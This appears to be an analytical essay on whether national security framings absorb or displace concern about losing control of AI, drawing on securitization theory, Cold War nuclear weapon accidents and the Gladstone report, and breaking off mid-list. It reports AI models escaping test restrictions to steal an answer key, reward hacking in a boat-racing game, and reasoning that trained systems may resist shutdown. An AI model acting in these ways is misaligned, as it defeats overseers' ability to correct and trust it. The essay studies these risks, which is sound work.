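# Whether national security framings absorb or displace concern about losing control of AI

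## What absorbing or displacing the concern would mean

Governments and security analysts increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, a label that covers several worries. Some officials fear that criminals or hostile states will use AI in attacks, some that a rival state will build the most powerful systems first, and some that people will lose control of the systems. The last concern has a long history outside security institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Security institutions that take up AI may put money and legal force behind this concern. They may also displace it by focusing on adversaries.

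### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer an AI system whose actions do serious harm. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot reach and keep breaking into networks after they try to shut it down.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misuse means that people use an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal group has a model write malicious code for a cyberattack.

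Misalignment can cause loss of control, but it can also be harmless. Bengio and colleagues hold that severe loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The tendency need not come from misalignment, since a person could instruct a system to escape oversight. Control can also fail when no system is resisting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On that view, operators who learn of a system's actions too late to reverse them have lost control of the outcome, even if the system is doing exactly what they asked.

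Experts have not settled on one definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A statement from a 2025 meeting of experts in Shanghai, one of several definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), adds that the systems must pose catastrophic and existential risks. A model that ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but not the other two. In the loosest usage, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control event.

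An incident in July 2026 fell somewhere in the middle of this range. According to The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access during testing got out and broke into a large online library to steal an answer key. The models went beyond the limits their operators had set, which is a step towards loss of control but well short of a system nobody can stop.

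### A danger with no enemy behind it

Security analysts usually start from an actor who means harm. They estimate what that actor can do and wants to do, then look for ways to deter, block or disarm it. This method suits misuse, which involves someone misusing the system, but it suits loss of control badly. The system may belong to the analysts' own government or to a friendly company, its makers may have meant well, and there may be nobody to threaten or bargain with. The remedy is also awkward because it consists largely of restraints on the analysts' own side.

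Steven Kelly, who co-wrote a framework for monitoring the risk of losing control of AI, concedes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people typically think of national security as state against state, whereas loss of control could undermine human agency whichever country builds the system. Kelly responds by defining national security more broadly, as a society's ability to govern itself, but security institutions may not work to that definition.

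*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the same US think tank, surveyed 111 security practitioners and experts between April and July 2026; 87 percent had worked or were working for the US government. When respondents chose their top three threats from advanced AI, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 39 percent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Yet 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the median estimate was 33 percent.

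These practitioners do not dismiss the danger, though they rank an enemy's use of AI well above it. The 39 percent may understate their concern, because "gradually ceding agency" describes a slow handover rather than a system that resists correction. The estimates also varied widely, with the middle half falling between 15 and 75 percent. The sample is small, and the study had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

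### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization is political scientists' term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that urgent and exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, extended it beyond the military to the environment, the economy, society and politics. They also asked how people come to treat something as a threat, rather than which threats exist.

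Securitization begins when someone with standing, the securitizing actor, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, the referent object. The declaration is a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. An audience then has to accept it, which might be a legislature, the public or a circle of officials, depending on whose consent the actor needs. If the audience accepts, the actor gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of normal rules. If the audience refuses, the actor has only attempted securitization. For example, a president completes the process by telling Congress that a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival and obtaining emergency funds to outbuild that rival.

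The theory does not require the threat to be real, only that the audience finds the portrayal persuasive. It also does not specify what the threat must be. The same president could name uncontrolled AI as the danger and obtain emergency powers to inspect domestic laboratories. Both speeches would make AI a security issue, but they would lead to nearly opposite policies. A government calling AI a security matter therefore does not by itself show whether concern about losing control gains or loses influence.

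*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded twenty-five texts from US government bodies, scientific organisations and news media, and found both threat-based and risk-based securitization. In the threat-based kind, speakers identify an adversary and call for exceptional measures. In the risk-based kind, they describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions and safety margins. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the report's codings and regulation for 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. Part of the gap comes from the type of document, since a defence-minded commission and an order setting rules would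 differ on almost any subject. The distinction is still useful here because loss of control has no adversary and fits the language of risk much more easily.

Securitization also involves more than words. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht treats AI as more securitized whenever decisions about it move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world, which can happen without any speech about survival.

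Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of humanity as a whole, not one state. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the concept in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* to describe what happens above the level of states. One example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Such appeals are inherently weak because humanity has no outsider to define itself against, whereas a visible rival strengthens a state's sense of who "we" are. Nathan Sears, whose dissertation abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, concluded from historical cases that success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether security in humanity's name would safeguard people or globalise power.

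### Reasons to expect absorption, and reasons to expect displacement

A security frame absorbs the concern when the officials who use it name loss of control and give measures, authority or money to preventing it. The case for expecting this is that security agencies already have budgets, legal powers to demand information, cleared staff and a habit of planning for disasters that may never come. Secrecy can also help, since a company might privately tell officials about an embarrassing failure it would never publish. Security programmes have sometimes examined dangers of their own making, too. In 1942, according to the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere.

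Some national security methods carry over to concern about losing control of AI. Intelligence analysts watch for "indications and warning", early signs that an attack is coming, and the Institute for Security and Technology applies the technique to AI with five levels of severity. The step from level three to level four depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that a runaway system would endanger each state individually, so a government could act against it for purely national reasons and protect others in the process. They think it is easier to get one state to act than to start with a multilateral agreement.

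Displacement means that attention and measures go to other threats, above all rival states, at the expense of preventing loss of control. The argument for it looks at the incentives of the same institutions. People whose job is to watch for adversaries tend to find them, and an official who proposes to slow a domestic project has to explain why the rival will not use the delay. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, contains the judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Secrecy is a drawback in this argument, because officials who classify a failure keep it from outside researchers who could have checked the repair. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds a longer-term worry that military standards for acceptable risk can set precedents for civilian systems,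 so thresholds that officials loosen in the name of security may spread.

The survey gives some support to both sides. Respondents leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety, which suggests that they are open to the concern as individuals. But they also reported that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control, and the shortfall they cited most often in defending against AI threats was slow response. Individual belief in the danger has evidently not been enough to create mechanisms for dealing with it.

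### Four questions for judging a case

A security framing can also narrow the concern, which is a third outcome between absorbing and displacing it. This happens when people keep terms such as "human control" but apply them to a smaller problem. In the survey, 96 percent of respondents said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A law requiring this would be worth having, but it would do nothing about an AI system that escapes from a research laboratory.

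Four questions help to tell the outcomes apart.

1. Do officials name loss of control, in the sense of people being unable to correct, stop or steer a harmful system?
2. Do any measures bind the state's own AI systems, including those that companies build under its jurisdiction? Export controls on a rival do not count.
3. Do authority, money or staff come with the words?
4. Does the concern survive when it conflicts with speed?

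| Question | Evidence of absorption | Evidence of narrowing | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named? | Officials describe the full problem | Familiar words refer to a smaller problem | Officials drop the subject or mention it in passing |
| Binds own systems? | Tests, limits or shutdown duties apply at home | Rules cover one setting, such as weapons | Measures fall on rivals and attackers |
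| Resources? | An office has the power and budget to act | Resources serve the smaller problem | Money or staff move from work on control to other threats |
| Survives speed? | Officials delay or restrict a useful system | Only the smaller rule holds | Officials waive safeguards to move faster |

The fourth question deserves the most weight because the first three are easy to satisfy when nothing is at stake. Mixed answers are likely. A government might fund research on loss of control but waive the resulting safeguards when a rival releases a stronger model. Displacement requires an existing concern, so a defence agency that never worked on loss of control has not displaced it merely by buying AI for the battlefield. Side benefits also need separate treatment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule that makes companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a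 trained AI model) against Chinese theft. Such a rule could reduce the spread of dangerous systems, but it would not show that policymakers had taken up the concern about loss of control.

A mention of "loss of control" in a document is weak evidence that the concern has been absorbed or displaced. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* lists uses of the term in a California law, a US Senate bill, the European code of practice and company safety policies, but notes that policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of it. One document may therefore use it for a misbehaving chatbot and another for a threat to civilisation. Drafters can also add the phrase to satisfy a reviewer or an ally without giving anyone a duty. Silence is also inconclusive, because an agency may test whether operators can shut a system down and classify the work as reliability or cybersecurity.

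If officials speak less about losing control of AI after their government starts to describe AI as a security issue, the new description may be the cause, but a new administration may equally have brought in both changes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise this possibility about their own material, in which threat-centred documents came mostly from the first Trump administration and risk-centred ones from the Biden years. They had too few texts to tell which explanation was right. Attention to losing control might already have been falling, or a wave of real cyberattacks might have given officials good reason to treat misuse as more urgent. Work on control might also have continued in classified form. A stronger case for displacement would need a record of officials citing a rival as their reason for dropping a safeguard, or similar evidence of why they made the choice. A comparison with a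 similar agency that kept its old description and its old priorities would also strengthen the case.

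## Nuclear weapon accidents in the Cold War

Security institutions' longest experience with a danger from their own side comes from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, American bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, crews dropped bombs by mistake, and a missile exploded underneath its warhead. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Engineers, generals and cabinet members argued for three decades about how much readiness to give up for safety. Many of their memos are now public and show why they adopted some safeguards and delayed others. Comparable Soviet records remain largely closed, so the history is mostly American.

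### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, treat these as separate requirements. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) pairs "always" with reliability and "never" with safety. The two conflict in practice. An extra switch makes an accident less likely, but it is also one more part that can fail in a war. A bomb in two pieces cannot explode by accident, but a crew needs time to assemble it.

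In early nuclear weapons, safety took priority over readiness. Crews kept the fissile material apart from the high explosive and inserted it only when they prepared the bomb for use. In the late 1950s the laboratories introduced sealed-pit weapons, in which the fissile material sat permanently inside a shell of explosive. These were ready at once, but a crash could now scatter plutonium or, in the worst case, set off a nuclear explosion.

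The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the new design's risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" in 1958, and that an officer told President Eisenhower the probability "approaches zero". Sandia's engineers were more guarded. In a 1959 study, they described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" for as long as the military wanted its weapons at high readiness. They warned that a government might mistake an accident for the start of a war, a fear that later helped to produce the US-Soviet hotline and accident notification agreements. They also counted lost readiness among the possible harms of an accident, warning that public anger could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness".

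### Goldsboro, January 1961

Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, kept some armed B-52s in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had an explosive yield of about four megatons, roughly 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

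Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 Sandia review that reconstructs what happened to the first bomb.

1. The twisting of the bomb bay pulled out a pin that kept the bomb's electrical generator from operating. The pin came out only if something pulled it sideways, but it was on a lanyard so that the crew could remove it from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell away, a cable pulled free and the generator began to supply power.
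3. Pressure-sensitive switches operated, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. Low-voltage and high-voltage batteries came on.
5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

One device, the ready-safe switch, stopped the sequence from ending in a nuclear explosion. It needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit to move from "safe" to "armed", and nobody had sent one.

The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its high-voltage battery never started. More worryingly, the impact turned the indicator on its ready-safe switch to "armed", though by luck it also broke the contacts needed to carry the current. A crash could therefore move the same kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

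In 1969, Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, reviewed the accident in a secret memorandum, *Goldsboro Revisited or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb*. Jones found that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed, and thought that an electrical jolt could easily have shorted the fourth. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes Jones's judgement that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

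Engineers in an internal Sandia film, which Wellerstein transcribes, acknowledge that some people read the accident more favourably, as a case where the last barrier held as its designers intended, but they add that the ready-safe switch had operated inadvertently in 30-some other incidents. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many thousands of times crews flew with such switches, but it rules out treating the switch as a near-perfect barrier.

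The count of four safeguards overstates the bomb's protection, since safeguards multiply protection only if they fail independently. At Goldsboro, the removal of the pin led to nearly everything else, because the pressure switches, parachute and batteries operate whenever a bomb drops with its generator working. Against this kind of crash, the bomb arguably had two barriers, the pin and the arm/safe switch, and the break-up of the aircraft removed the pin.

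Senior officials knew how serious the accident was. According to notes of a January 1963 meeting, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". He was arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so the accident was already part of a debate about who should control them.

### Palomares and Thule

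In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling tanker over Palomares, on the Spanish coast, killing seven crew members. Conventional explosive in some of its bombs detonated on land and spread plutonium, and the US Navy took months to recover another bomb from the Mediterranean. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near the US air base at Thule, Greenland. All four of its bombs broke up and contaminated the ice, which crews spent about four months removing. In a teaching document for the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, Reese notes that these were the only two US accidents to disperse nuclear material widely.

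Strategic Air Command cut back its airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. This is the clearest case of officials giving up a ready force after accidents, but it is weakened by the fact that the flights mattered less by then than they had in 1961. Missiles in silos and submarines had taken over the most urgent targets. The official reason for the first cutback was rising cost and falling need, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history of safety, security and control by an engineer who led much of the work.

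### Safety devices, and a dispute about zeros

Engineers had to prevent several kinds of accident, and each called for its own device. In an implosion bomb, the high explosive has to detonate at many points almost simultaneously to squeeze the fissile core evenly. A fire or a bullet might set it off at a single point, and a weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation produces practically no nuclear yield. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the bomb's own circuit would fire all the detonators correctly.

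Permissive action links are coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon by keeping it from working until someone enters a code held elsewhere. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia developed them for weapons in foreign countries, where a rogue officer, an ally or a captor might try to use one. Some officers resented the locks. Stevens recalls that an Air Force lieutenant colonel was hostile towards Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon nuclear official, because of them.

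Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. According to Blair, the launch checklist required crews to confirm that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force denied the story in 2014, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. No public record settles the matter. If Blair was right, commanders obeyed an order to install a safeguard but made it useless so that it could not delay a launch.

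Sandia responded to crashes and fires by developing the enhanced nuclear detonation safety system in 1972, and the system entered the stockpile in 1977. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) explains the design. Engineers put the parts that fire the weapon inside an exclusion region, a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Arming power can enter only through two openings, each with a strong link, a switch that stays open under severe stress. One strong link closes when an operator enters specific coded information, and the other when it senses motion that matches the weapon's intended flight.

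Enough heat or crushing could still defeat the strong links, so the designers added a weak link inside the region. The weak link is a component the weapon needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor, that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. In a fuel fire, it should fail first and disable the bomb before the barriers give way.

The laboratories also developed insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off in a crash and so less likely to scatter plutonium. It holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful.

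### The 1968 standards

Before 1968, a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation but did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens recounts that this troubled Walske because, if the figure applied to each of about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be one in a hundred, which no politician could have defended. In March and April 1968, Walske issued requirements with the units specified.

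| Situation | Permitted chance | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Premature detonation in normal storage and operation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Weapon lifetime |
| Premature detonation in an abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1,000,000 | Warhead exposure or accident |
| Yield above four pounds of TNT after the explosive detonates at one point | 1 in 1,000,000 | One-point detonation |

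For normal conditions, the same multiplication now gives 10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000 over the lifetime of the stockpile.

Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) describes a Defense Department list of 32 accidents up to 1980. If each had exposed one warhead with the one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation that the accident standard allows, the chance of at least one detonation would have been about one in 31,000. Several accidents involved more than one weapon, so 32 understates the number of warheads exposed. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Using that number raises the chance to about one in 830, but it treats many minor mishaps as if they were crashes.

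The weapons in those accidents did not meet the standard. Their designers, working before 1968, had paid little systematic attention to what a fire or a crash does to a circuit. Fire can char a circuit board until it conducts electricity, and melted solder can flow back and reconnect a broken path. Walske's figures went into the requirements for future weapons, but the letter did not oblige anyone to rebuild existing ones.

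The new design plausibly reduced the risk to one in a million per accident. The House panel put the chance of a strong link failing in an accident at less than one in a thousand, so the chance of two independent links both failing is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000. A weapon with only one such barrier would have carried a risk of about 3 percent over 32 accidents. The calculation assumes that the links fail independently, and Goldsboro had exposed a weakness in that assumption. The panel also conceded that nobody can confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident. Engineers can still test parts, look for overlooked accidents and remove the largest known risks.

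### The fight over retrofits

Resistance to safety work began inside Sandia. In the 1960s an engineer there, Tom Brumleve, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which contrasted the laboratory's large staff assessing reliability with its small staff assessing safety. Managers withdrew the memo and kept one copy because they thought it could damage Sandia's standing. Stevens found the memo unfair but credits Brumleve with starting the debate that led to Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, in February 1968, and then to a dedicated safety department.

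Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk and proposed fitting the new system to older models. Sandia's leaders heard the case on 1 February 1974. Two vice presidents objected that a retrofit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

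Peurifoy and a supportive vice president, Glenn Fowler, took the case to Washington, with little effect. They then put it in writing in the "Fowler letter" of November 1974, which recommended that the government retire or retrofit seven weapon types over the next decade and replace four others. The letter proposed keeping these weapons off quick-reaction alert (in which armed aircraft stand ready for take-off) until then, except for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

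Officials mostly responded with detailed studies of each weapon, which Stevens calls delaying actions. Sandia engineers tried to persuade them with the "Burned Board" briefing, in which they showed components damaged by fire and crushing. Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, reacted angrily. By 1990 the engineers had briefed about 5,000 people.

The studies did not settle the argument, because nobody could calculate how unsafe an old weapon was. According to the National Security Archive's account of the 1987 Sandia review, officials responded to this uncertainty by reasoning that, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually as new weapons arrived. This reasoning was weak, because even if each of the 32 accidents had carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear detonation, 10,000 times the standard,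 there would still have been about a 72 percent chance of no nuclear detonation.

Concerns about readiness and cost discouraged safety retrofits. Weapons had to come off alert to be retrofitted, and the budget for improving the stockpile gave priority to new weapons. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so operational requirements took precedence when the two conflicted.

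Safety advice met much less resistance when following it did not take a weapon off alert. Between 1973 and 1977, Stevens led a study of how the civilian agency responsible for making warheads moved them around the country. The study found that aircraft crashes at take-off and landing were the main source of severe accidents, and the agency promptly stopped air shipments. In 1990 its successor, the Energy Department, still flew only warheads with insensitive explosive, while the Defense Department had no such rule. The House panel noted that the military faced harder logistics because it had weapons overseas.

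### What the Drell panel changed

The SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile carried by bombers on alert, became the test case. Its older warhead, the W69, lacked the new safety system. A fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash by another aircraft on the same runway, could have engulfed several missiles in flames. In September 1980 an alert B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from its missiles. Bombers on alert still carried the SRAM-A ten years later.

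Political attention ended the stalemate. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the matter with the energy secretary, and *The Washington Post* published the story in 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the missile from alert bombers that June and made the peacetime ban permanent by the end of the year.

The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell, to review the whole arsenal. They reported in December 1990 that 52 percent of weapons had the modern detonation safety system and 25 percent had insensitive high explosive. They saw no technical reason for further delay in fitting the safety system to every weapon. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that the risk of accidental detonation was greater for some warheads than designers had believed.

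Much of the panel's advice concerned organisation. Officers whose promotion depended on the service that used a weapon sat on the committees that judged its safety, which the panel called a conflict of interest. It proposed independent "red teams" that would search for flaws and have direct access to senior officials when they disagreed with the designers. It also wanted to require advocates of a weapon to demonstrate its safety rather than rely on a lack of evidence of danger.

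The review gave the engineers' complaints official backing and brought the missing safeguards to the attention of Congress. The House panel asked for a policy review, but the Navy still kept the conventional explosive it had chosen in 1983 for the W88 warhead on its Trident II missile. According to the panel, insensitive explosive would have meant accepting lower yields, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight.

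The end of the Cold War also brought about much of the improvement in safety. Later in the 1990s, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from the disarmament organisation Los Alamos Study Group, concluded that retiring weapons had resolved most of the panel's concerns. It is hard to say how much the engineers would have achieved if the Soviet Union had remained a pressing rival.

### Were the safeguards good, or was the country lucky?

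The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee (interactive complexity) and in which trouble spreads faster than people can intervene (tight coupling). Adding safety devices can increase the risk by creating more interactions. Researchers in the high reliability school, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, were more hopeful. They attributed good safety records to backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

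The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. Sagan looked for near misses that the optimistic theory would not predict. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

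Sagan used Thule as an example of a backup system that created a danger. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the early warning radar at Thule so that its crew could report whether an attack had silenced the station. A crash that set off one of the plane's bombs could have destroyed the radar and looked to commanders like the attack they were watching for. Sagan also argued that commanders who feared blame had reason to play down incidents, so the organisation learned less from those incidents than the high reliability school would expect. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

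Todd La Porte, a founder of the high reliability school, replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. La Porte's group had described how a few organisations achieved unusually good results and had never claimed that good management could prevent all accidents. Others objected that Perrow's theory is too hard to refute. Its supporters can attribute accidents to complexity and their absence to luck, and there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. Near misses are ambiguous for the same reason. The officer on the runway may show that the system was close to failure or that it had enough slack to recover.

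Sagan's argument that organisations learn poorly from danger is more convincing than his argument that accidents are inevitable. The record does not prove that an accidental detonation had to happen eventually, but the delays after 1974 are evidence against any theory in which organisations correct dangers once their own experts have found them.

Eric Schlosser brought this history to a wide audience in *Command and Control* (2013), after six years of interviews and document requests. The book follows an accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, when a technician dropped a tool that pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Schlosser credits the safety devices and the people who fought for them, but also stresses luck, and argues that a country with nuclear weapons should spend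 whatever is needed to keep them safe. Engineers such as Peurifoy and Stevens, who are central to his account, were parties to the dispute. The National Security Archive points out that a complete history would need more from the Pentagon and the military commands.

### The four questions

US officials discussed the danger of accidents from the late 1950s, at first mainly to dismiss it. After the Goldsboro accident, officials at cabinet level were alarmed. Safety measures such as strong links and coded locks restricted only US weapons. The government also put resources into a safety department, research programmes and eventually new warheads, although reliability and new production took priority.

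The evidence is mixed on the fourth question, whether the concern survives when it conflicts with speed. Safety sometimes took priority even while the rivalry was still intense. A review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with its circuits and launch it. Walske backed a civilian official who thought the Navy's fix was inadequate, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars. But for 16 years after the Fowler letter, officials left weapons on alert that their own experts had told them to withdraw.

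On balance, the security institutions absorbed concern about nuclear weapon accidents, but they did so slowly and put readiness first. Displacement would have meant taking people and money away from safety, but the safety engineering continued throughout. The long delay matters because one bad crash during those years could have made the reforms irrelevant.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

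The closest parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is in how the institutions that control them behave. A military that depends on AI will want systems that always act when ordered and never act otherwise, but additional checks may slow them down. Its leaders may also treat a run of near misses as proof of safety. To counter that habit, the Drell panel proposed independent critics and a burden of proof on the weapon's advocates, and both remedies would apply to AI with little change. The lesson that safeguards must be independent of each other would also apply, since several safeguards on an AI system add little if one flaw can defeat them all.

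The technical comparison is much weaker because a bomb has no goals. It does not search for a way around its ready-safe switch, and it behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two strong links because heat and impact are not directed at the weaker one. An AI system that pursues a goal, however, may treat a safeguard as an obstacle, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of testing in July 2026.

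Known physics also covered the ways a bomb could fail. Sandia's staff could burn a circuit board or crush a switch and measure the result. Their knowledge had gaps, as the three-dimensional models revealed, but they knew which quantities to measure. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control.

Security analysts often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. In a nuclear weapon accident, a faulty switch is a vulnerability, but the bomb never becomes an adversary. Cold War safety engineers had to overcome reluctant managers and commanders, but they never had to plan for a weapon that resisted them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests that powerful autonomous AI could blur the distinction between vulnerability and threat, because a weakness in oversight could allow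 the system itself to become a threat.

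## The Gladstone report and emergency planning for loss of control

The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation works against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it invited bids for a study of the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, won the contract. It proposed licensing the most powerful American AI systems and banning those above a certain size, but almost none of its plan became policy.

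### How the State Department came to commission it

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone and had earlier run an AI start-up, began briefing US officials in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but told the brothers that another team was responsible. The nonproliferation bureau was the first office whose mandate fitted the subject. It paid $250,000 for help deciding whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors.

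beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces Gladstone's description of the commission as the first assessment of risk from "weaponized and misaligned AI". Loss of control was therefore part of the job from the start, at least as the contractor understood it.

For *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spoke with more than two hundred people over thirteen months, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. Mark Beall had worked at the Defense Department. They delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024, and GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates its public release to 11 March.

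The first page of the Gladstone report carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a department official repeated this to CNN. The report is therefore much better evidence of what one bureau was willing to fund than of what the government believed.

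### From misalignment to a security threat

Harris and colleagues pair two dangers throughout, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is their term for the gravest kinds of misuse, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a cyberattack on the power grid. They define loss of control as a failure of AGI alignment in which a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but Harris and colleagues use it for AI that outperforms them.) Their definition of loss of control leaves out systems that are not superhuman but still do serious harm that their operators cannot stop.

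A companion volume, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), explains the reasoning behind the second danger in four steps.

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so they train a system on a measurable stand-in. OpenAI trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the wrong way, smashing into walls, because that earned more points than racing.
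2. Even a well-chosen objective may not be the one the system learns, as in the experiment where an agent ignored a coin that researchers had moved.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, has more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. Training that rewards success may therefore produce systems that resist shutdown and correction.
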